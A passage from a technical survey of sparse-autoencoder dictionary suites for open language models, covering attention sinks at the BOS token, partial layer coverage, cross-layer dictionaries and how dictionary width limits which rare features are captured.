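Gemma 2 fits both accounts less well. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations as appearing abruptly in one layer, but the LessWrong post shows them growing gradually through every layer of Gemma 2 2B. The post suggests that the extra normalisation at the end of each Gemma block limits how much any one block can add.

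Training may also favour large activations at the first token. Every later token can attend to it, and *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) finds that training gradients, which determine how the model's weights change, are most concentrated there. Normalisation divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of the activation, so a huge activation shrinks that gradient.

### Why heads attend to it

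Before a head computes queries and keys, the model normalises the residual stream. If a vector has 2,048 entries, one equal to 400 and the rest equal to 1, its root mean square is about 8.9, so normalisation reduces the large entry to about 45 and the others to about 0.11. The large entry makes up almost all of the normalised vector. Since the large entries keep nearly the same proportions in every token that has them, normalisation turns all such tokens into nearly the same vector.

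Within a head, these tokens therefore have nearly the same key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that such keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to other keys, so it gets a high score whatever the text is about. A token that draws attention in this way is called an attention sink.

*The curious case of the bos token* tests the link in GPT-2 Small by slightly increasing the largest entry of the BOS activation after normalisation. In layers 4 to 11, attention to BOS rose for 99.9 percent of head-position combinations.

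Attending to BOS can leave a head with almost no effect. If BOS is position 0, the head's output at $t$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_s A_{ts}v_s = A_{t0}\,v_0 + (1-A_{t0})\,o_t ,$$

where $o_t$ is what the head would return if BOS were not there. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, the BOS token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so the first part is small. A head that gives BOS 90 percent of its attention then adds about a tenth of $o_t$. If BOS gets only 50 percent, the head adds about half of $o_t$, or five times as much. Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head can't simply attend to nothing, and the sink gives it a way to come close.

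### How much attention BOS receives

Researchers at MIT HAN Lab described attention sinks in 2023 while trying to make models handle very long inputs. Discarding the oldest tokens to save memory ruined the output as soon as the first few were gone. When the researchers permanently kept the first four tokens, along with a sliding window of recent ones, models could process more than four million tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2025) later found sinks across language models, even when the first token had no important meaning.

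In Llama 3.2 1B, Mao and colleagues found that the first token received 89 percent of the attention in the third layer, averaged over all heads and positions in ten sentences. This average is somewhat inflated because the first token can attend only to itself, and the next few tokens can attend to few others. In a ten-token sentence, a head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the first token 29 percent on average.

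They also overwrote the supposed trigger, entry 894, at the first token. At values of −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to about 46 percent. At values of −2.5 or higher, the share stayed near 89 percent. Other tokens in their example had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in that entry, so giving the first token an ordinary value did not remove the sink. Changing the entry can therefore switch off the sink, but something else must help to maintain it.

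The share of attention that goes to the BOS token varies by layer and model. The LessWrong post reports that this share is often more than 50 percent, and that it is substantially higher in Llama 3.2 than in Gemma 2. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* found that the share in GPT-2 rises after the early layers and remains high. In the sparse version of the model, it is close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

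### Models that don't need a sink

If sinks exist to reduce a head's output, a model that can do this another way should not need them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The table gives each model's sink ratio (a measure of how common sinks are among its heads), largest activation, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better).

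| Change to the model | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Gate for each channel, set by the current activation | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Gate for each head, set by the current activation | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Fixed gate for each head | 41.3% | 1,884 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |

A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. Sinks nearly vanished, without making predictions worse, when the factor depended on the current activation, but a fixed factor hardly reduced them. This is good evidence that models use sinks to adjust heads from one token to the next, and not just to weaken some heads permanently.

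The last row of the table shows that sinks can exist without very large activations. A model trained only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 showed the reverse, with a sink ratio of 13.0 percent but activations as large as 38,470. The researchers infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes another approach, in which changes to the training method produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model with no extreme activations.

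OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have a learned sink term. As MIT HAN Lab explains, each head has one trainable number, $b$, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of an additional token:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{S_{ts}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{s'} e^{S_{ts'}}} .$$

The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than one. If ten tokens all score 0 and $b = 5$, their weights sum to about 0.06, so the head outputs very little without attending to BOS.

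These designs would make a model easier to analyze with a suite. A gate set by the current activation depends on one position, so an analyst could trace it to the latents active there without comparing tokens. The Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models have neither gates nor a learned sink term, so their attention heads must use a token as the sink.

### How much is lost

The BOS activation is easy to recover because, at any given site, it is identical in every text. The token, its position and the model's weights are always the same, and the causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting it. One run of Llama 3.1 8B gives its residual stream at BOS for every layer, a total of 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers. No feature that varies with the text, such as one for deception, can be active at BOS.

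*The curious case of the bos token* shows that one vector per layer at BOS can be enough for a working model. It modifies GPT-2 so that a learned vector replaces the residual stream at BOS after each MLP. The model trained successfully and still gave BOS substantial attention, although every entry of its residual stream at BOS stayed between −3 and 3. It is unclear whether this change reduces accuracy, because the ordinary models trained from scratch for comparison became unstable, possibly through a coding error.

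The same argument applies to the user prefix at the start of a chat, since only fixed tokens come before it. It does not apply to the prefix of a second user turn, because the conversation before it varies. Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat dictionaries on documents with one user turn, so the training data contained no later user prefixes either. The model's activations at end-of-sequence tokens also vary, because these tokens can attend to the whole text. The training data omits those activations, though they matter little for predicting the text that came before.

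The more serious loss is how much attention each head gives to BOS, which varies from token to token. In the earlier example, "board", "chalk" and "teacher" had scores of 7, 4 and 4, and "board" received 91 percent of the attention. If BOS is added with a score of 9, it takes 87 percent and leaves "board" with 12 percent. If the BOS score then drops to 5, "board" gets 81 percent. Whatever lowered the BOS score made the head attend to "board" almost seven times as much, although the score for "board" stayed the same.

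A head that attends less to BOS has a larger output, so a dictionary on the head outputs records the effect of attention to BOS but doesn't identify it as the cause. A "board" latent could be weakly active because there was little evidence for "board", or because the head attended mostly to BOS.

An analyst can recover much of the explanation, and more easily than for other tokens. Since the BOS key $k_0$ is constant in each head, the score for BOS depends only on the query:

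$$S_{t0} = \frac{(R_t\,q_t)^{\top}k_0}{\sqrt{d_h}} ,$$

where $R_t$ is the rotation for position. With the normalisation scale held fixed, this is a sum over the latents active at $t$, plus bias and error. Instead of thousands of pairs, there is one term for each query-side latent. The key must come from the stored BOS vector, because the suite's dictionaries offer no reliable breakdown of it. Lorsa's sink units cover some of this behaviour directly.

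### Handling BOS when splicing in a dictionary

To measure added loss, researchers splice a dictionary's reconstructions into the model. A poor reconstruction at BOS can badly disrupt the model, because it changes the key and value that every later token uses.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied dictionaries trained on a base model to its chat version, and vice versa. The dictionaries mostly worked well but failed on activations with extreme norms, such as those at BOS. Fewer than 1 percent of activations were like this, but they caused errors that spread through the model, so the researchers excluded these activations from most of their tests.

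With Gemma Scope or Llama Scope, the safe procedure is to put BOS before the text, keep the model's own activation at that position and use reconstructions at the ordinary tokens. Omitting BOS doesn't avoid the problem, because the first ordinary token then usually becomes the sink, and the dictionaries have not learned to reconstruct it in that role. L0, FVU and any list of a latent's strongest activations should also exclude BOS. Keeping the original vector at BOS gives the dictionary no unfair advantage, because that vector contains no information about the text.

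Leaving BOS in can also produce misleading labels. Neuronpedia gives one latent in a layer 17 Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary for Gemma 2 2B the automatic description "instances of the special token" for the beginning of a sequence, even though the dictionary was trained without BOS activations. The latent probably activates on BOS because the BOS vector is so large. If that vector is 100 times as long as usual, a latent whose encoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with it gets as much input as it would from an ordinary vector pointing exactly in the encoder direction. Such a latent may represent something quite different in ordinary text.

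Further training can also teach a dictionary to handle these tokens. Kissane and colleagues trained their Mistral 7B base dictionary further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, including the extreme ones. It then matched a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and had a lower L0. They did not check whether its latents were equally interpretable.

### Sinks at other tokens

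Some tokens other than BOS also have extreme norms. Kissane and colleagues recorded which tokens had norms above a chosen threshold in the middle layer of several models.

| Model | Share of all tokens | Which tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 0.05% | All BOS |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 0.17% | 29% BOS, the rest within the first ten positions |
| Gemma 1 2B, base and chat | 0.19% | All BOS |
| Mistral 7B | 0.19% | 63% BOS, 26% first newline, 11% paragraph symbols |
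| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.22% | 53% BOS, 46% newlines |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why full stops and newlines can become sinks. In the early layers, some heads attend from these tokens mostly to the tokens themselves, regardless of what came before. This makes them nearly equivalent to a first token, which can attend only to itself, and the same MLP then amplifies them.

A long run of one repeated word can have a similar effect. In the discussion under the LessWrong post, a researcher who had studied this failure links it to the sink mechanism. Like the two copies of "board", the repeated tokens have identical values in the first layer of a rotary model, so a repeated token gets the same result from attending to any mixture of them as from attending only to itself. The model then treats each repeated token as if it were the first in the sequence.

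Excluding special tokens does not remove these sinks from the training data. In Mistral 7B, it would leave 37 percent of the extreme activations in place. A single stored vector cannot fully replace them either. Their normalised activations are nearly constant, but the text determines which full stop or newline becomes a sink, and the smaller entries of its activation can still hold information about what came before. Keeping the original activation at such a token when splicing therefore lets information bypass the dictionary, which does not happen at BOS. A user can check for such tokens by listing the positions with the largest norms, and should report any exempted from reconstruction.

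## Layers sampled in part and features spread across layers

Gemma Scope is layer-complete for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but for the 27B model it has dictionaries at only three of 46 layers, all on the residual stream. With three sites per layer, that is 3 of 138 layer-site combinations, or about 2 percent. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27B, but only at two widths. Its widest dictionaries cover four layers per model. Most of its multi-layer dictionaries are limited to the same four layers or to the two smallest models.

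### Coverage by model, layer, site and width

In the table, "three sites" means attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. For widths, "k" means 1,024 latents, so 16k is 16,384, and 1M is about a million. A crosscoder is a dictionary shared by several layers.

| Model (number of layers) | Every layer | Selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26) | Three sites: 16k, 64k; transcoders: 16k | Residual stream: four more widths at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12, 19 |
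| Gemma 2 9B (42) | Three sites: 16k, 128k | Residual stream: four more widths at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned (42) | None | Residual stream: 16k, 128k at layers 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46) | None | Residual stream: 128k at layers 10, 22, 34 |
| Gemma 3 270M (18) and 1B (26) | Three sites and transcoders: 16k, 256k; cross-layer transcoders: 256k, 512k | Four layers: three sites and transcoders at 64k; residual stream at 1M; crosscoders from 64k to 1M |
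| Gemma 3 4B (34), 12B (48) and 27B (62) | Three sites and transcoders: 16k, 256k | Same as for the smaller Gemma 3 models |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | Three sites and transcoders: 32k, 128k | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (32) | Residual stream: 32k | None |
| Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (24 to 64) | Residual stream: 32k to 128k | None |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (36) | Cross-layer transcoder: 32k per layer | None |
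| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32) | None | Residual stream: 64k at layer 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (80) | None | Layer 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 (61) | None | Layer 37 |
| gpt-oss-20b (24) | None | Layer 15 |

The four selected layers in each Gemma 3 model are at about 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of its depth. In the 27B model, which has 62 layers, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. In the model card, McDougall and colleagues recommend the dictionaries at these four layers for most uses, and those for every layer only for full circuit analysis.

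The last four rows are releases by Goodfire. Its dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B has an L0 of 121. Goodfire announced two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* and described them as the first for any model of that size. OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope R1* covers a much smaller Llama model that bears the R1 name because it was trained to imitate R1's reasoning.

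Two of the releases, *Qwen-Scope* and Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, date from 2026. *Qwen-Scope* includes the largest model in the table with dictionaries at every layer, a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights on each token. OpenMOSS's Llama Scope 2, with its Lorsa layers, also covers every layer, but only of Qwen3-1.7B.

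### The text used for training

A dictionary can also miss features because of the data its makers chose to train it on. If a feature is never active in that data, no latent can learn to represent it, even if the dictionary is very wide.

Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary, using the same kind of text that the first Gemma generation was pretrained on. Zhengfu He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. The Qwen Team used its own pretraining data, which other researchers can't inspect. The original Gemma Scope covers only one instruction-tuned model, the 9B, and has dictionaries for only three of its layers.

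Gemma Scope 2 has much better coverage of chat. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that every SAE trained on a pretrained model has a version fine-tuned for the instruction-tuned model. The user prompts for fine-tuning come from OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two open collections of chatbot conversations, so long runs of tool use are probably rare or absent. The fine-tuned dictionaries also start with the latents learned from ordinary text. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier findings that few latents need replacing when a dictionary moves from a base model to its chat version. Those findings support the method for common features, but a rare feature that appeared only during instruction tuning would contribute little to the training loss and might not get a latent.

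The 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models also accept images, which enter the transformer as vectors at token positions. McDougall and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text alone and report no tests on images. Some latents may respond to both a picture of a dog and the word "dog", but nothing in the training encouraged latents to represent purely visual properties. The dictionaries therefore cover every layer of these models only for text processing, mostly in short documents.

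*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that Goodfire trained its SAE for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhuo and colleagues used a 5:2:1 mix of ordinary text, written-out reasoning and instruction-following examples.

### What the layers on either side reveal

An analyst with the weights can record activations at any layer, so an unsampled layer lacks only a dictionary. The residual stream gives some reason to expect that a dictionary from a nearby layer will help. Let $r_\ell$ be the stream after layer $\ell$, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be what the layer's attention block and MLP add. For two sampled layers of Gemma 2 27B,

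$$r_{22} = r_{10} + \sum_{\ell=11}^{22} (a_\ell + m_\ell) .$$

Anything in the residual stream at layer 10 is still there at layer 22 unless a block cancels it. But 24 block outputs are added between those two points, and the dictionaries show only their combined effect. If layer 13 writes a feature that layer 18 uses and layer 20 erases, that feature may not appear in either dictionary.

The argument from persistence doesn't apply to attention and MLP outputs. Each block computes a new output, so a dictionary for one block's output is little help in describing the next block's. Gemma 2 27B has no dictionaries for either kind of output at any layer.

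Some features occur mainly in a narrow range of layers. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for latents that respond almost exclusively to one word and its variants. They found 364 in dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, 91 percent in the first layer. A partial suite that started a quarter of the way up the model would have missed most of these. Gemma 2 2B's single-token latents were spread more evenly over its layers, so which layers a suite skips matters more in some models than in others.

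### Matching latents between layers

How far one can extrapolate from a sampled layer depends on how many layers its features persist across. Researchers commonly study this by matching each latent in one layer's dictionary with a latent in another's. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) did this for Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, without running any text through the model.

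Their method, SAE Match, looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that makes the paired latents as similar as possible. Using only decoder directions, it minimises

$$\sum_j \big\lVert \theta^A_j\,\mathbf{d}^A_j - \theta^B_{\pi(j)}\,\mathbf{d}^B_{\pi(j)} \big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two layers and $\theta_j$ is the activation threshold of latent $j$. The residual stream gets longer from layer to layer, and the thresholds rise with it. Multiplying by the threshold puts both directions on the scale of the actual activations, which improved the matches. The full version also compares encoder weights and biases.

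To check the pairs, the researchers gave a language model the published descriptions of both latents and asked whether they meant the same thing. Before layer 10, almost no pairs did. In later layers the share rose, and similarity to a starting latent declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers. If features in Gemma 2 27B last for a similar number of layers, the midpoints between its sampled layers are just outside that range, at six layers from the nearest dictionary. Features may last longer in a deeper model, but the 27B suite can't be used to test this because it has no dictionaries for neighbouring layers.

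The failure in early layers may be partly due to the dictionaries. The researchers used a standard selection whose L0 varied from 59 to 141 over the first few layers. When they chose dictionaries with more similar L0s, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. They also acknowledge that some features do not match one to one. A latent may split into two at the next layer, or two may merge, but SAE Match gives each latent exactly one partner.

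In another test, the researchers skipped a layer of the model. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, transferred each latent's activation to its matched latent in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result there. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the model's prediction loss only slightly. But passing on the first dictionary's reconstruction, without matching any latents, did at least as well. The test therefore shows that the residual streams of neighbouring layers are similar, but it is little evidence that the matched latents have the same meaning.

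Estimates of turnover vary widely with how a match is defined. Cho and colleagues matched two latents if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In Gemma 2 2B, 82.8 percent of latents in the first layer had no match in the second, and 51.9 percent of those in the second had none in the third. After that, fewer than 5 percent lacked a match. In GPT-2 Small, the figures for the first two layers were 86.8 and 16.0 percent, and 60 to 70 percent of latents persisted in later layers.

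A cosine of 0.3 is a lenient threshold, since two directions that just meet it share only 9 percent of their squared length. The same study's other measure, which compares the 50 main directions of neighbouring dictionaries, shows less continuity. Later layers of Gemma 2 2B averaged only 0.51, where 1 means that the two sets of directions span the same space. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) uses a much stricter threshold, a correlation of at least 0.95 between two latents' activations. By that standard, more than half of all latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80 percent in later layers.

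Even a perfect matching procedure would leave some latents unmatched, because dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs trained on the same MLP output in Pythia-160M that differ only in their random starting values. About 35 percent of latents occurred in just one of the nine. So when a latent has no match in the next layer, the model may have dropped the feature, or the second dictionary may have learned a different set of features. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra training runs with different random seeds at its four selected layers, so researchers could measure how many latents go unmatched in Gemma 3 because of the seed alone, a control that the studies of Gemma 2 lacked.

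Matching can also suggest where a latent came from. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) compares a latent with every latent in three earlier dictionaries, which cover the previous residual stream, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. A close match in the residual stream suggests that the feature persisted, while a close match in the attention or MLP output suggests that the corresponding block produced it. When all three similarities are low, cosine similarity can't explain the latent's origin.

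One reason for such cases is that a latent can have two parents. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) studies triples in which a latent in the stream and a latent in the MLP's output together produce a third. It examines whether comparing directions in pairs would find the same triples, and its title indicates that this can fail. The approach needs dictionaries before, inside and after each layer, so it couldn't trace features across the layers of Gemma 2 27B that lack dictionaries.

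### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

Instead of matching latents after training, one can train a single dictionary on several layers. Its purpose is to find cross-layer features, which persist through several layers or which several layers write together. A crosscoder does this for activations. In the general form, its latents read from all the chosen layers and reconstruct all of them:

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,r_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat r_m = W^m_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + c_m .$$

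Each crosscoder latent has one activation but a separate decoder direction for every layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction gradually changes across layers. If a feature persists through four sampled layers, four ordinary SAEs need four active latents to represent it, while a crosscoder needs one.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses a simpler design for the Pythia models. It trains a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer, treating each layer's activations as separate training examples. This also gives a persistent feature the same latent across layers, but only if the feature's direction stays nearly the same.

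Gemma Scope 2 uses weakly causal crosscoders. Each latent reads from a single layer and can reconstruct only that layer and later ones, so it can't use later information to describe an earlier activation:

$$f^\ell = \sigma\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,r_\ell + b^\ell\big), \qquad \hat r_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} W^{\ell\to m}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f^\ell + c_m .$$

Both $\ell$ and $m$ range over only the four selected layers. In the 27B model, a crosscoder latent may show that a feature was present at layers 16 and 31, but not which layers in between changed it. The crosscoder may entirely miss a feature that existed only between those two layers.

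A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) applies the same idea to the computation in the MLPs. With $x_\ell$ for the input of the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y_m$ for the predicted output of the MLP at layer $m$, and without biases, as in Zhuo and colleagues' version,

$$f^\ell = \sigma\big(W^\ell_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x_\ell\big), \qquad \hat y_m = \sum_{\ell\le m} W^{\ell\to m}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f^\ell .$$

Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers. An MLP output contains only what that MLP adds, so neither a CLT nor an ordinary transcoder needs further latents for a feature that merely stays in the residual stream. A CLT helps when successive MLPs add to the same feature. Ordinary transcoders use a latent in each layer for this, whereas a CLT can use one latent that writes to all of those layers. The skip term in Gemma Scope 2's ordinary transcoders partly addresses the same problem,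 because it can pass on a linear effect of an earlier feature without a latent.

CLTs are large because they need a decoder matrix from each layer to itself and to every later layer. Zhuo and colleagues study a 36-layer model, so they need $36 \times 37/2 = 666$ of these matrices. Each has 4,096 by 32,768 entries, so the decoder has about 89 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the language model it describes. McDougall and colleagues also name the quadratic growth in the number of matrices as one of their main difficulties, and they trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models.

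### Shorter graphs

McDougall and colleagues compared attribution graphs built from their CLTs with graphs built from single-layer transcoders, and found that the CLT graphs generally had fewer nodes and connections. They plot curves for only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", given to the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. The CLT graph for this prompt needed fewer latents to account for any given share of the total influence on the answer. Skip terms shortened both kinds of graph. Anthropic had reported a similar advantage for CLTs, but McDougall and colleagues do not report how much the advantage varies.

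A shorter graph is easier to read but may omit real steps. Suppose feature A at layer 3 causes the MLP at layer 8 to write B, and B causes the MLP at layer 14 to write C. If B and C nearly always follow A in the training data, a CLT can learn a latent for A with decoder directions for all three outputs. It then needs one active latent instead of three, and the graph shows A leading directly to C. On a text where something else blocks B, the model would not produce C, but the CLT would still predict it. Single-layer transcoders can't skip B this way because their latents for layer 14 read only that layer's input.

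In the CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, early latents do take over some of the reconstruction from later ones. Zhuo and colleagues allow 360 active latents per token across the 36 layers, and the number in each layer is learned in training. The third layer gets 13.8 of them, although its MLP output is relatively easy to reconstruct, while the last layer gets only 0.9. They explain that early latents can write to every later layer with little drawback, and that these latents partly reconstruct the last layers' outputs. They credit the observation about early layers to Lange and colleagues, whose 2026 LessWrong post argues, in the words of its title, that CLTs are "incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits". The layer to which a CLT assigns a latent is therefore weak evidence of where the model computes the corresponding feature.

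Distributing the latents freely across layers, instead of putting an equal number in each, improved the graphs by the usual measure. The average replacement score on 100 prompts rose from 0.577 to 0.617, so about 38 percent of the influence on the answer still began in error terms. A high score also doesn't rule out the shortcut described above, because it measures only how much influence runs through latents, not whether the latents correspond to the model's own steps.

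### Two attention layers in one dictionary

Attention features may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this on value vectors, which contain what the heads can copy from each token. They chose layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of all heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both sets joined.

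Jermyn and colleagues compared the third, joint SAE with the two separate ones by adding the separate SAEs' L0s and combining their errors. At equal error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active latents, and at equal L0, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. They consider this significant evidence for cross-layer attention representations.

The saving is remarkably large. If each separate SAE has $k$ active latents and $s$ of them represent the same features in both layers, a joint SAE needs $2k - s$ active latents. This is half of $2k$ only if $s = k$, so the two layers would have to share essentially all their active features, unless the joint dictionary is also better for some other reason. Value vectors in both layers may well contain the token's identity, which an induction head needs to copy. The heads could then read the same content from the residual stream but use it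 for different purposes, so the result doesn't show that the two layers carry out one attention behaviour together.

The comparison may also favour the joint SAE, because the researchers combined the two separate SAEs' errors by adding them and dividing by $\sqrt2$. This is reasonable if the errors are equal lengths, since joining the vectors produces an error $\sqrt2$ times as long. But "normalised" error usually means a fraction of variance, and two equal errors of that kind should be averaged. In that case, dividing by $\sqrt2$ instead of 2 overstates the separate SAEs' error by 41 percent. The researchers do not specify in their short research note which measure they used.

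In a related experiment, the team combined CLTs with attention-output dictionaries that could also write to several layers. Compared with ordinary attention-output SAEs, this reduced the error at a given L0 and simplified the attribution graphs somewhat. No suite in the table includes similar dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders cover only the residual stream and its CLTs cover only MLPs, so its attention dictionaries are separate for each layer.

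### Counting the same feature at every layer

Lieberum and colleagues' total of "more than 30 million learned features" for Gemma Scope comes from adding up the widths of dictionaries that often describe the same content. The dictionaries for every layer and site contribute

$$26 \cdot 3 \cdot (16{,}384 + 65{,}536) + 42 \cdot 3 \cdot (16{,}384 + 131{,}072) \approx 25.0 \text{ million}$$

latents, and six dictionaries with about a million latents each bring the total to 31 million. This counts two different models. Within each model, it counts a feature once for every layer where it persists, again in the output of the block that wrote it, and again at each width.

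McDougall and colleagues saw this repetition when they built their multi-layer dictionaries. They first tried joining the latents of several single-layer SAEs, but many latents from different layers represented more or less the same concept. So they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they kept, excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

To see how much repetition matters, take only the residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives their total over 26 layers as 425,984. If matching is one to one and a share $p_\ell$ of the latents at each later layer is new, the number of distinct latents is

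$$16{,}384 \times \Big(1 + \sum_{\ell=2}^{26} p_\ell\Big) .$$

The table applies this formula to the turnover rates above. The last two rows are only illustrations, because they assume constant rates and the strict criterion was not applied to these dictionaries.

| Share of latents new at each layer | Distinct latents |
|---|---|
| 82.8%, then 51.9%, then 5% (cosine of 0.3) | 57,000 |
| 50% throughout | 221,000 |
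| 80% throughout | 344,000 |

The total of 425,984 latents is about 1.2 to 7.4 times too high, depending on which latents count as the same. A lenient threshold merges latents that share little more than a general direction, while a strict one separates latents that differ only in strength or because of training noise. Nobody has a reason independent of the dictionaries to prefer a particular threshold, so we can't find the number of features in a model by counting latents across layers.

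The problem is larger in Gemma Scope 2. Its dictionaries for every layer and site of the five pretrained models together have over 150 million latents, not counting transcoders. The fine-tuned versions for the instruction-tuned models double that number, although each starts as a copy of an existing dictionary.

Removing all the repeats would not make the list complete, because the same Gemma 2 2B dictionaries can also omit features altogether. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, they left 6 percent of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53 percent at layer 22.

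## Dictionary width and reconstruction error

Even where a site has its own dictionary, the model may represent a feature that no latent matches. The dictionary may be too narrow to include the feature, or may split it among several more specific latents. A more specific latent may also take over the feature on some tokens, leaving the general latent inactive there, which is called absorption. Finally, part of an activation may not be a sum of a few fixed directions, and no latent could represent such a part.

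| Why a latent is missing or incomplete | Example | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Too few latents | A London borough with no latent | Can add the latent |
| Splitting | Eleven latents for San Francisco | Tends to split it further |
| Absorption | "Starts with S" inactive on "short" | Tends to make it worse |
| No sparse sum fits | Part of the error in middle layers | Little or none so far |

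### Why rare features need more latents

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) described three SAEs for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The model could name every London borough, so the researchers checked whether the largest SAE had a latent for each one. They put each borough's name in a short prompt, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude describe each latent. A person then judged whether any description specifically indicated the borough. They found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

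A dictionary can represent a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The test could also miss a borough's latent if that latent was not among the five most active. The count therefore measures how many boroughs had an easily found latent of their own, which matters to someone searching a list of latents by name.

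The researchers tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) to see which concepts get a latent. Common names usually had one and rare names did not. In each dictionary, a name's chance of having a latent passed 50 percent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live latents, because 65 percent of its latents were dead.

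The training objective helps explain this pattern. Suppose that latent $j$ is active on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens and lowers the squared error by $g_j$ on average when active. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, it improves the average loss by roughly

$$p_j\,(g_j - \lambda).$$

The best dictionary with room for $M$ latents contains the $M$ most valuable ones. If $\lambda$ is small, a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 and reduces the reconstruction error there by 0.1 is worth 500 times as much as one that occurs on one token in 10 million and reduces it by 0.2. When there isn't room for both, the rarer feature is left out, however much it affects the model's behaviour when it occurs.

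Under the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs about 10 million live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens. Gemma Scope's widest dictionaries have 1,048,576 latents, about a tenth of that number, and a dictionary with 16,384 latents has about one six-hundredth of it.

More latents also require more data. Lieberum and colleagues trained the million-latent dictionaries on 16 billion tokens, in which a concept that appears once in 1,048,576 tokens occurs about 15,000 times. If a latent needs that many examples, learning the rarer concept would take about 150 billion tokens. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so training would take roughly 90 times as much compute.

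These figures are only a rough guide to Gemma Scope. The rule comes from one model, and the frequencies come from searching text for single words. Templeton and colleagues also trained their SAEs on text much like the model's training data, so they could not tell whether a concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in the model's and the model learned little about it.

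### Wider dictionaries in the suites

To study the effect of width, Lieberum and colleagues trained residual-stream dictionaries at one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They doubled the width at each step from 16,384 to 524,288 and used matching sparsity penalties. At equal L0, the wider dictionaries reconstructed the stream better.

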